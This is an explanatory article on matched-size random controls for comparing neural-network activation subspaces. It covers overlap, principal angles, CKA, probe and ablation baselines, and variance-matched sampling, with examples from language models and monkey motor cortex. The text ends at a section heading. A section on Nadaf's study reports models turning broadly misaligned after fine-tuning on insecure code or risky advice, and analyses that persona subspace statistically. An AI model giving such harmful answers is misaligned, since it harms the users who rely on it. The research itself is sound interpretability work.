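# Matched-size controls for comparing subspaces of neural network activations

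## Why the size of a subspace affects what is measured in it

Suppose researchers find a subspace of a neural network's activations that seems special because it looks similar across several tasks, or because the network fails when they remove it. In a matched-size control, they repeat the measurement in another subspace of the same size that they have no reason to think is special. If the result is the same, size alone could explain it. However, "size" has more than one meaning, and two subspaces can be the same size in one sense but differ greatly in another.

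### Activations, subspaces and projections

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. If the list has d numbers, the activation is a point in a d-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Much of the research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what such vectors contain, describes the residual stream as a "shared memory" for the layers.

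A subspace is a flat region through the origin of the activation space. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. In general, k independent directions span a subspace of dimension k, and papers also call k its rank.

Any activation h is the sum of a part that lies in the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The part inside is the projection of h, the point in the subspace nearest to h. To compute it, take k mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace and make them the columns of a matrix Q. Then Qᵀh gives the k coordinates of h along those vectors, and QQᵀh gives the projection as a vector in the full space. Ablation replaces h with h − QQᵀh and runs the rest of the network, so later layers receive an activation with no component in the subspace.

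Activations vary more across inputs in some directions than in others. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, measured along that direction. For any unit vector u, this variance is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the d × d covariance matrix. The variances along any d perpendicular directions add up to the total variance. A k-dimensional subspace's share of the total variance is the sum of the variances along k perpendicular directions within it, divided by the total. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

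The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to the ones already picked, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The overlap is the mean squared cosine of these angles. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal (every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other) and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is one half.

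### A toy space

Suppose an activation space has 100 dimensions, and its coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero. Ten coordinates each have variance 9, and the other 90 each have variance 1/9. The total variance is 10 × 9 + 90 × 1/9 = 100, and the ten high-variance coordinates account for 90% of it.

A ten-dimensional subspace drawn at random, with every orientation equally likely, carries 10% of the total variance on average. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/100, so the expected variance along the vector is 100/100 = 1. Ten such directions, perpendicular to one another, therefore carry 10 on average. The standard deviation across draws is about 1.1 percentage points. The subspace spanned by the ten strong directions has the same dimension but carries nine times as much variance as the random average. Ten of the weak directions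 carry 1.1% of the total.

Spectra this uneven are not unusual. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which studies feed-forward layers, includes a calculation for synthetic spectra in which the variance of each principal component falls off as a power of its rank. When the exponent is above about 1.2, fewer than a tenth of the directions account for 80% of the variance.

### How each measure changes with k

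**Variance carried.** Adding a direction to a subspace never lowers the variance it carries, because no direction has negative variance. But a larger subspace can carry less variance than a smaller one it does not contain. In the toy space, the ten strong directions carry 90% of the variance, while fifty weak ones carry less than 6%.

**Overlap.** If one subspace stays fixed and a larger one grows by adding directions, their overlap cannot fall, and it reaches 1 when the larger one fills the space. If both grow, the overlap can fall. For example, two identical lines have overlap 1, but if each gains a new direction perpendicular to everything in the other subspace, the overlap drops to one half. Overlap still usually rises with size, since random k-dimensional subspaces overlap by k/d on average. Large enough subspaces must also share some directions. Two planes through the origin in three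 dimensions always share a line, so their overlap is at least one half. Two 60-dimensional subspaces of the toy space share at least 20 dimensions, so their overlap is at least one third.

At the small ranks common in work on language models, chance overlap is tiny. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted four-dimensional subspaces from the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each subspace captured how activations in one subject domain shift when the prompt describes the speaker as reckless instead of careful. The mean overlap across four unrelated domains was 0.513. The chance value is 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so dimension cannot explain the overlap.

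For the same reason, a right angle between two subspaces is weak evidence that a network represents two things separately. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one classifier to read the correct answer from the residual stream and another to read the answer the model was about to give. The weights of each classifier span a subspace of three or four dimensions. The mean principal angle between the two subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in later layers. For random subspaces of matched size, it is about 88.7°. The two subspaces are therefore unusually close in the middle layers, but in later layers they are about as far apart as random ones.

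**Similarity of representations.** Other scores compare the activations themselves rather than the directions that span the subspaces. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes two sets of activations for the same inputs and measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one set match those in the other. Park and colleagues projected activations onto their two subspaces and obtained CKA scores of 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The subspaces can have these scores and still be nearly perpendicular, because coordinates in perpendicular subspaces can vary together.

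Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA depends on dimension. Take two unrelated sets of activations with n samples each, with d₁ and d₂ dimensions and variance 1 in every direction. The true covariance between a coordinate of one set and a coordinate of the other is zero, but the sample covariance has an expected squared error of 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ such pairs, so the squared errors add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. After CKA's scaling, chance similarity grows in proportion to d/n when both sets have d dimensions. If researchers first project both sets onto k dimensions, k replaces d.

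This growth is an average over unrelated data, and a particular pair of representations can score lower as dimensions are added. The growth is also weaker when variance is uneven across directions. For two unrelated sets that both have the toy space's covariance, the high-variance directions dominate the score, and with many samples chance CKA is about 12/n instead of 100/n.

For scores based on neighbours, however, chance agreement does not depend on dimension. These scores count how often two representations agree on which inputs lie nearest to a given input. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance agreement is 10/1,023, just under 1%. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models and corrected the scores for chance, including the inflation that comes from searching many pairs of layers for the best match. The correction lowered the correlation between linear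 CKA and the capability of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from activations. Adding directions to the subspace cannot worsen the probe's best possible fit to its training examples, because the probe can give the new directions zero weight. Adding directions can still lower accuracy on new examples, because each one gives the probe another way to fit noise.

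Cover's theorem, as presented in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), gives the probability that a linear boundary through the origin perfectly separates points with random labels. For 20 points in no special arrangement, that probability rises from about 1% in five dimensions to 50% in ten and 100% in twenty, even though the labels contain nothing to learn. On average, the largest separable set has twice as many points as there are dimensions. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses this dependence on dimension to define a measure called "manifold capacity", the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions that suffice to separate them.

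In practice, held-out accuracy tends to rise with dimension. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed a 64-dimensional residual stream for the nesting depth. The probe explained 44% of the variation in depth when it used the whole stream and 8% when it used only the first ten principal components. Comparisons between models show a similar trend. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), probes for positive and negative emotion did better on held-out emotions in models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, wider models usually also have more parameters and more training, so width may not be the cause.

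**Damage after ablation.** Adding directions to a subspace never shortens the part of an activation that ablation removes, and at k = d ablation removes the whole activation. The damage to the network's behaviour usually grows too, but this isn't guaranteed, because a newly removed direction might have been interfering with the task. To measure this growth, Sharma and colleagues ablated subspaces in which a probe could read the distance between brackets, and random subspaces of equal rank. They recorded the mean drop in accuracy on brackets whose partner lay at least ten positions back.

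| Dimensions removed, of 64 | Drop, probe-found subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |
| 64 | 0.931 | 0.959 |

The random column shows that removing a randomly chosen half of the space does more harm than removing the probe's 32 dimensions, so the drop of 0.458 at that size is not evidence by itself that the network depends on the distance signal. The runs vary widely at 16 and 32 dimensions, so the gap there is uncertain, but at eight dimensions or fewer the contrast is clear. In the last row both ablations delete the entire residual stream, and the difference between them is noise. The same team also removed the probe's directions from the vectors that the network uses to compute attention, the step that links a closing bracket to its opener. Attention to the correct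 bracket fell by 0.778 at eight dimensions and by 0.890 at 32. They give no random-subspace results for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to size.

Random ablation does so much harm here partly because the network is narrow. In large models, removing a few random dimensions often makes no visible difference. After Nadaf trained the Qwen model on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. With a random four-dimensional subspace removed at three layers throughout that training, the rate was 27.5%. One reason may be that large trained networks respond to small changes in very few directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) traces small changes from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the last and finds that only about seven of 4,096 directions persist. *FishBack* (2026) estimates that fewer than ten directions affect the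 predictions of models of that scale, compared with tens to low hundreds of the 768 in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. A small random subspace barely overlaps with so few directions. Both estimates apply to small changes, though, and an ablation can be a large one.

### Three meanings of size

Even in large models, subspaces of equal rank can carry very different amounts of the activity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests a classifier that identifies the language of a text from a model's activations. Ablating a random subspace left its accuracy at 100%. Ablating the same number of principal components, which carry far more of the activity, reduced it substantially in three of the models, even though the components were fitted without any information about language. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent tree structures, ranks its comparison subspaces by how hard they should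 be to beat, and places principal components above a random subspace of the same dimension.

"Size" can mean the number of dimensions, the variance in those dimensions, or the length of the change that an intervention makes to the activation. In the toy space, ablating the ten strong directions changes an activation by a root-mean-square length of √90, about 9.5, while ablating ten random directions changes it by √10, about 3.2. These lengths are the square roots of the variance in each subspace because the activations average zero. If the mean is not zero, ablation also removes the part of the mean that lies in the subspace, so the change can be large even where the variance is small.

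When researchers add a vector instead of removing a component, they choose the vector's length, so it can be independent of the variance along that direction. For a toy activation, adding a vector of length 3 along a strong direction, where the standard deviation is 3, produces a shift the size of an ordinary fluctuation. Along a weak direction, where the standard deviation is 1/3, a vector of the same length shifts the activation by nine standard deviations.

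Nadaf's two main experiments matched the size of their random controls in different ways. In the removal experiment, the random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace. In the reverse experiment, which added a persona direction to the untouched model, the random vector had the same length as the persona direction. At the highest dose that left the model coherent, the persona direction produced 45.4% misaligned answers and the random vector produced none. Neither control matched the activity that the persona subspace carries. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal result therefore cannot separate the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any directions the model uses heavily.

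Researchers take four approaches to matching, which they often combine. The first is to match dimension, using random subspaces with the same k and every orientation equally likely. The spread of their results (the null distribution) shows what effect any k directions would have. The second is to match the variance carried, reasoning that removing high-variance directions does harm whatever they encode. Similarly, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares 26 features linked to self-correction with random features that are active about as often and as strongly. The third is to match the procedure, applying the same fitting method to data or a network without the claimed structure, because a search for special subspaces may find one anywhere. The fourth is to compare results across a range of k, on the view that no single size is enough.

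## Matching only the number of dimensions

A dimension-matched control is a random subspace drawn with every orientation equally likely. Drawing it requires only the width d of the activation space and the dimension k of the subspace under test. The draw doesn't use any activations, so the control doesn't depend on which prompts the researcher collected.

A control that matches only the number of dimensions has no settings to adjust. It uses a random subspace, with every orientation equally likely, and *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) notes that only one probability distribution over the k-dimensional subspaces stays the same under every rotation. Two teams can therefore agree on what a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space is. Other controls depend on an estimate or a judgement, about which the teams could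 disagree. To match variance, researchers must first estimate the covariance matrix, which changes with the prompts. To match the procedure, they must decide what counts as data without the claimed structure.

For measures that depend only on principal angles, the null distribution has an exact formula. A random subspace has no preferred direction, so its angles to a target have the same distribution whatever the target is. *A Geometric Approach to Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2010) relies on this property. *Probabilistic Schubert Calculus* (2016) gives the joint density of the angles, including for subspaces of unequal dimension. For two planes in four dimensions with principal angles θ₁ ≤ θ₂, the joint density is 2(cos²θ₁ − cos²θ₂). *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives the density of the largest angle alone. A researcher can therefore calculate how surprising an overlap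 is without simulation. The damage after ablation has no such formula, so researchers have to estimate it by running the network with random subspaces removed.

### How to draw a random subspace

1. Fill a d × k matrix G with independent draws from the standard normal distribution.
2. Orthonormalise the columns, which means replacing them with k perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The usual method is the QR decomposition, G = QR, in which Q holds the new vectors and R is upper triangular.
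3. Use the columns of Q as the basis of the control subspace.

This works because the probability density of a vector of independent normal numbers depends only on its length. Rotating G therefore leaves its distribution unchanged, so no orientation of the subspace is more likely than another. For a four-dimensional control in 5,120 dimensions, the draw takes 20,480 random numbers.

*Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) notes that the QR decomposition of a square Gaussian matrix yields a uniformly distributed Q if every diagonal entry of R is positive, which standard software does not guarantee. *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* gives a correction, which for real matrices amounts to negating each column of Q whose diagonal entry in R is negative. Negating a column does not change the span, so the correction matters only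 if a control uses the columns themselves, for example by adding one to the activations. Without it, a common version of the algorithm returns a first column whose first coordinate is always negative.

Other researchers can repeat the draw exactly if they know the dimensions, the software and the random seed. Park and colleagues report the method for their random CKA baseline (QR decomposition of a Gaussian matrix), the number of draws (32) and the seed (1729).

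### What chance predicts

Take a fixed unit vector and a random k-dimensional subspace. Only their relative orientation matters, so the calculation can fix the subspace instead and make the vector random. Let the subspace be the span of the first k coordinate axes. A random unit vector is a list of d standard normal numbers g₁, …, g_d divided by its length, so its squared projection onto the subspace is

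(g₁² + … + g_k²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²).

The d terms gᵢ²/(g₁² + … + g_d²) have the same distribution and add up to 1, so each has mean 1/d and the sum of the first k has mean k/d. This sum follows a Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2) distribution because it has the form X/(X + Y), where X and Y are independent sums of k and d − k squared normal variables. When k is small compared with d, its standard deviation is about √(2k)/d.

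Let the columns of A and B be orthonormal bases for two random subspaces of dimensions p and q, with p ≤ q. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles, so the squared cosines add up to the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. That sum is also the total squared length of the projections of A's p columns onto the subspace spanned by B. Each column contributes q/d on average, and expectations add even when the columns are dependent, so the expected total is pq/d. Dividing by the number of angles, p, gives an expected overlap of q/d, or max(p, q)/d in general.

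For Nadaf's four-dimensional subspaces, the chance overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, has a standard deviation of 0.00028.

Large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) estimated how many of Llama3-8b's 4,096 dimensions the model needs for a given text. The method ranked directions by how strongly the text's activations lay along them, then restricted the layers' outputs to the top n directions. For a short passage about the meaning of life, the model predicted the text as well as usual once n reached 1,886. Two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 1,886/4,096 = 0.46.

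When tailcalled compared the subspaces of four texts, the total squared cosine for each pair matched the pq/d rule to within about 1%. The overlap of nearly one half was therefore about what would be expected by chance, not good evidence of a shared core of English grammar, and tailcalled called it a null result. The match does not rule out a small amount of shared structure. For two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions, the total is 868 with a standard deviation of only about 0.35, so a 1% departure would be far too large to be due to chance.

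tailcalled treats these totals as the number of dimensions that two texts share. Two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions have no direction in common, however, because their dimensions add up to less than 4,096. The total comes from many partial alignments. At exactly half the width of the space, as *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* shows, the angles between large random subspaces spread evenly from 0° to 90°. With 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096, about 228 of the angles fall below 10°. A researcher who looked only at the best-aligned directions would find hundreds of near matches between unrelated subspaces.

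The random angle of about 88.7° that Park and colleagues report follows from similar arithmetic. Each of their classifiers has one weight vector per answer option. Adding the same vector to all of them does not change which option scores highest, so the team subtracts the average weight vector, which leaves three dimensions when there are four options. In a stream of about 4,000 dimensions, AᵀB is then a 3 × 3 matrix whose entries behave almost like independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1/√d. The singular values of such a matrix average 1.42/√d, which is 0.022 when d is 4,096, and the angle with that cosine is 88.7°. The angle between two random lines would average 89.3°.

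Near 90°, a small change in angle means a large change in overlap. If all three angles were 80°, the overlap would be 0.030, or 41 times the chance value of 3/4,096. If they were all 60°, the overlap would be 0.25, or 341 times chance.

### The persona subspace

Nadaf's study of personas used dimension-matched controls for both geometry and ablation. The study examined emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf asked whether the structure responsible for this behavior was already in the model before that training.

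To extract a persona subspace, Nadaf had the model write one response under a neutral prompt and then read it twice, once with a prompt describing the author as reckless and once with a prompt describing the author as careful. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the author. Twelve prompts and 24 layers gave 288 such differences for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). The four strongest directions among them formed the domain's subspace. The overlap between domains ranged from 0.479 (medicine and code) to 0.545 (finance and sports), with a mean of 0.513, or 657 times chance.

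That result rules out the possibility that the four sets of directions are unrelated. It does not show that personas are unusual, because the same method found even more overlap for writing style. Nadaf built style subspaces from contrasts such as formal against casual, and topic subspaces from different subject framings, using twelve pairs of descriptions for each. Style subspaces overlapped by 0.801 across domains (1,025 times chance) and topic subspaces by 0.455 (582 times chance). Nadaf attributes the high style score to a formal register looking much the same in medicine as in code.

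The overlap across domains therefore could not show whether the persona structure was just a kind of style. To test this, Nadaf merged the four domains' subspaces into one eight-dimensional core for each contrast and compared the cores. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, both below a threshold of 0.30 set in advance. Nadaf concluded that persona is a distinct structure with a stylistic component.

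The persona core also captures between 89% (code) and 94% (sports) of each domain's subspace. The chance value Nadaf lists for this figure, again 0.00078, is much too low because the core is derived from the subspaces themselves. Even if all 16 original directions were perpendicular to one another, the best eight-dimensional core would capture half of them on average, so the observed values of about 0.9 should be compared with 0.5.

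Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while ablating persona subspaces of up to four dimensions at three of its 48 layers. Nadaf stopped the ablation before testing, so the results reflect what the model learned while those directions were removed. A second language model judged the answers.

Removing the four-dimensional persona subspace cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random four-dimensional subspace left it almost unchanged, at 27.5%. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so removing any four directions destroys some information. Nadaf chose the random control to test whether that loss alone would reduce misaligned answers as much as removing the persona subspace did. The number of dimensions, the choice of layers and the ablation itself therefore cannot explain the effect.

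Ablating the subspace only while an already misaligned model generated its answers had a weaker effect. It reduced the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, while ablating the random subspace gave a rate of 28.2%. Nadaf could not tell whether the misalignment no longer depended on the subspace alone or whether ablation at that stage is a weaker intervention.

Removing the subspace during training also had a large side effect. The unablated model gave the reckless financial advice it had been taught in 90% of the relevant test answers, and the ablated model never did. Nadaf therefore leaves open whether the ablation removed a misaligned persona or the ability to adopt any character. Ablating the random subspace left the rate at 89%, but it also left the model's alignment unchanged, so this control does not help decide between the two explanations.

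Nadaf acknowledges that the random control also did not match the persona subspace's share of activity. A random four-dimensional subspace carries about 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace carries much more. Before the experiment, Nadaf decided to rely on a different test if the median projection onto every persona direction was below 5% of the typical activation size, but at least one direction reached that threshold. For a random direction, the median would be about 0.9%. Nadaf did not run a control using a random subspace with an equal share of activity, which would have tested whether a large share alone explains the result. The random control was also a single draw.

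This control was easy to beat, since removing a few random dimensions often does little harm to a large model. Nadaf's reverse experiment, which added a persona direction to the untouched model, strengthens the evidence that the persona directions affect misalignment.

### Why ratios to chance can mislead

For two k-dimensional subspaces, the ratio of an overlap to its chance value is the overlap multiplied by d/k. The same overlap therefore looks more impressive in a wider network:

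| Width d | Chance overlap for k = 4 | Ratio to chance of an overlap of 0.513 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0625 | 8 |
| 128 | 0.0313 | 16 |
| 768 | 0.0052 | 98 |
| 4,096 | 0.00098 | 525 |
| 5,120 | 0.00078 | 657 |

In every row the subspaces are equally well aligned. The largest possible ratio is d/k, which is 1,280 for four dimensions out of 5,120. A ratio of 657 is 51.3% of this maximum. For 1,886 dimensions out of 4,096, even identical subspaces have a ratio of only 2.2.

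The ratio of overlap to chance also changes with k. The persona subspaces overlap one another 2.8 times as much as the persona core overlaps the style core (0.513 against 0.182). As multiples of chance, these overlaps are 657 and 116, and the gap doubles to 5.6 times only because the subspaces have four dimensions and the cores have eight. Nadaf avoids this problem by comparing the overlaps themselves.

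Two subspaces can overlap far more than chance predicts and still differ in most of their directions. Nadaf reasonably treats the persona and style cores as distinct structures, even though they overlap 116 times more than random subspaces would. Park and colleagues also reasonably conclude that their prediction subspace is clearly separate from the directions that directly set the scores of the answer symbols. The mean angle between the two is 65° to 70° at the layers where the team intervenes. If all the individual angles were in that range, the overlap would be at least 160 times chance.

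Counting standard deviations from chance does not solve the problem, because the standard deviation also shrinks as the network gets wider. For two subspaces of equal, small dimension, it is about √2/d. An overlap of 0.513 is therefore about 45 standard deviations above chance for four dimensions out of 128, but more than 1,800 for four out of 5,120. A more stable score is (overlap − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical subspaces. For an overlap of 0.513 and k = 4, this score is 0.48 at a width of 64 and 0.51 at a width of 5,120. For 1,886 dimensions out of 4,096, an overlap of 0.5 scores only 0.07.

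The effect is more extreme in the space of a model's weights, which can have billions of dimensions. Nadaf measured whether the first step of training on a dataset pushes a model towards misaligned answers, using the cosine between that step and the direction in weight space that most favours such answers. For random steps, the cosine had a standard deviation of about 0.0000086. The average cosine for insecure code was 0.019, more than 2,000 times as large, but it was higher still for harmless chat data (0.024) and for insecure code paired with the wrong prompts (0.032). Every step computed from real text had a far larger cosine than a random step, so exceeding the random baseline was not evidence of misalignment. Nadaf relied instead on comparing insecure code with the same code presented as educational, which showed a small but consistent difference.

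Sometimes the formula gives the wrong chance value. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three separately misaligned models and found a similarity of 0.90 after removing a component common to all three. The formula gives a typical cosine of 0.014 for two random directions in 5,120 dimensions. But removing a shared component leaves similarities even between unrelated models, and random modifications put through the same steps had a similarity of 0.11. The observed similarity is therefore about 8 times the chance value, rather than 64 times.

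### Structure without specificity

The dimension-matched control is most useful when a raw score looks high but is not. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) studied small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. The task was addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97.

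One of Mehendale and Chopra's networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. They compared the 89 strongest directions of its first-layer weights at the end of training with the 89 strongest at earlier steps, using the mean unsquared cosine of the principal angles as the score. The score was 0.837 at about the time the network began to generalise. Random subspaces of this size score 0.773, partly because any two 89-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space share at least 50 dimensions, so a score of 0.837 doesn't show that the final subspace was nearly in place. Mehendale and Chopra concluded that most of it took shape later.

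Their transformer experiment shows a limit of the control. The model had one layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. All runs memorised their training sums within 250 steps, and those that grokked took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new sums. Seven runs did not reach that accuracy within the 25,000-step limit.

Mehendale and Chopra compared the 11 strongest directions that attention writes to the residual stream with the 11 strongest that the next component, a feed-forward block, reads from it. The mean cosine was 0.923 in 14 runs that grokked and 0.248 over 300 pairs of random subspaces. (The mean squared cosine for random subspaces would be 11/128, or 0.086. The mean of unequal cosines is always lower than their root mean square, which here would be 0.293.) With only the random control, a researcher might have concluded that grokking brings the two components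 into alignment.

The seven runs that never grokked had nearly the same alignment. They differed in weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Three runs with the weakest penalty averaged 0.839, three with a stronger one averaged 0.918, and the one run with the same penalty as the successful networks scored 0.947, above those networks' average. Mehendale and Chopra therefore say the alignment is not specific to grokking. It probably results from training in general. In this design the feed-forward block's input varies only along directions that attention writes, so strengthening its weights along other directions would help little.

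The alignment is real, and the random control correctly showed that it is far above chance. But the random subspaces match the trained ones only in their number of dimensions, and they don't come from training at all. Only a comparison with the runs that failed to grok could show whether the alignment had anything to do with grokking.

The ablation experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* also beat a random control without showing that the effect was specific to the language directions. In three of the four models, removing ten dimensions estimated from differences between languages cut the language classifier's accuracy to between 24% and 36%. This did far more damage than random ablation, but so did removing principal components fitted without language labels. After either set of directions was removed, the language was still linearly decodable from what remained of the activations.

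## Matching the variance a subspace carries

In a large network, a random subspace is a weak control because it carries little of the variance in the activations. A few directions carry most of that variance, and a randomly oriented subspace barely aligns with them. In the toy space, ten random dimensions carry 10% of the variance on average, and a draw that carried 20% would be about nine standard deviations above that average.

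Suppose ablation did damage in proportion to the variance it removed, whatever the directions encoded. A subspace made of five strong and five weak coordinates carries 45.6% of the toy space's variance. Removing it would do more than four times as much damage as removing ten random dimensions, and no random draw would come close. A researcher with only dimension-matched controls might conclude that the subspace encoded something important when it only carried a lot of variance. Nadaf's persona experiment does not rule out this possibility. To do so, researchers compare the target with subspaces that carry similar variance.

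### Preparing and moving

The approach comes from neuroscience, where an activation is a list of firing rates, one for each recorded neuron. Neurons in the motor cortex are active both while a monkey prepares to reach and while it reaches. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) asked whether preparatory and movement activity occupy the same subspace. They trained two macaques to wait for a signal before reaching to one of eight targets, and recorded 127 neurons in one animal and 98 in the other. They then computed the top ten principal components of the activity during 300 milliseconds of preparation and, separately, during 300 milliseconds of movement.

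To compare the two sets they defined an alignment index:

A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

The columns of D are the ten movement components, C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest eigenvalues of C, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the preparatory variance in the movement subspace, and the denominator is the most that any ten-dimensional subspace could capture. The index is therefore 0 if the movement subspace captures none of this variance and 1 if it captures as much as possible.

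Unlike overlap, the index gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose preparatory activity varies along two axes, with variance 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and the movement subspace is a plane that contains one axis and is orthogonal to the other. The overlap is one half either way, but the index is 0.9 if the plane contains the first axis and 0.1 if it contains the second. The index can also change when the two datasets swap roles, so *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* averages the index over both assignments. The name is not quite standard, since *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* uses "alignment index" to mean the plain overlap.

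Elsayed and colleagues found an index close to zero in both monkeys. Their highly simplified model with perpendicular subspaces had an index of 0.04. But two unweighted random ten-dimensional subspaces overlap by only about 0.08 among 127 neurons and 0.10 among 98, so a low index might arise by chance. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that a fairer baseline would use only the space that the activity occupies, which has far fewer effective dimensions than there are neurons.

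### Drawing subspaces from the activity

A covariance-sampled control needs one more step than a dimension-matched one:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the activity.
2. Fill a d × k matrix G with independent standard normal numbers.
3. Multiply G by Σ^½, the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Each column is now a random vector with covariance Σ, so it tends to point where the activity varies most.
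4. Orthonormalise the columns.

In the toy space, each column's entries have standard deviation 3 on the ten strong coordinates and 1/3 on the 90 weak ones. The strong coordinates therefore contribute 90 to the column's expected squared length, and the weak ones contribute 10. After the column is scaled to length 1, about 88% of its squared length lies on the strong coordinates on average, so the expected variance along it is 0.88 × 9 + 0.12 × 1/9, or about 8. By comparison, the variance is 1 on average along an unweighted random direction and 9 along a strong coordinate.

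Ten such directions together carry less than ten times the variance of one. All ten lean towards the same strong coordinates, so they partly overlap, and making them perpendicular pushes some of them towards the weak coordinates. The table compares the resulting subspace with the two extremes. The figures for covariance sampling are approximate averages.

| Ten-dimensional subspace | Share of variance | Overlap with the ten strong coordinates | Overlap of two independent draws |
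|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted random | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Covariance-sampled | 64% | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| The ten strong coordinates | 90% | 1 | – |

The last column shows how much the choice of control can matter. An overlap of 0.3 is three times the chance value for unweighted subspaces, but well below the chance value for covariance-sampled ones. Covariance sampling therefore makes it harder to show that two subspaces are unusually similar and easier to show that they are unusually separate.

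Elsayed and colleagues argued that preparatory and movement activity occupy separate subspaces. They estimated the covariance from all times in the task and drew 10,000 random samples, each with ten "preparatory" and ten "movement" dimensions. The observed index was significantly lower than in the random samples for both monkeys (P < 0.001). It was also lower than in four published models of motor cortex, three of which place some or all of the preparatory dimensions inside the movement subspace. They concluded that the two sets of dimensions are "actively misaligned". The two sets are still linked, since a linear map from the preparatory state predicted the later movement state with an R² of at least 0.95.

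An overlap far below that of variance-matched controls does not by itself show that two subspaces are actively misaligned. Suppose preparation uses five of the toy space's strong coordinates, movement uses the other five, and noise leaves a measured overlap of 0.04. Random five-dimensional subspaces confined to the ten strong coordinates overlap by 0.5 on average, so 0.04 is far below chance by that control. But unweighted five-dimensional subspaces of the whole space overlap by 0.05, close to the measured value. Two unrelated subspaces would therefore also look actively misaligned under the first control, because their own activity determines which coordinates are strong, and the controls are drawn from those coordinates.

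The result from the monkeys is good evidence against the assumption in most models that preparation and movement share one pool of directions. It is weaker evidence that something pushes their subspaces further apart than unrelated subspaces would be. *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* simulates both a shared space and unrelated subspaces. For the first, it draws random samples from a single fixed space, which gives the overlap to expect if nothing changes over time. For the second, it shuffles the dimensions so that the two subspaces keep their variances but have no relationship.

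The baseline also depends on how many dimensions the activity fills. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the same random test to recordings from motor cortex and to a network model of it. In both, the observed index was much smaller than the random index. When noise added dimensions to the model's activity, both indices fell. Indices from different recordings are therefore hard to compare unless each comes with its own baseline.

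### Self, prey and gaze in the human hippocampus

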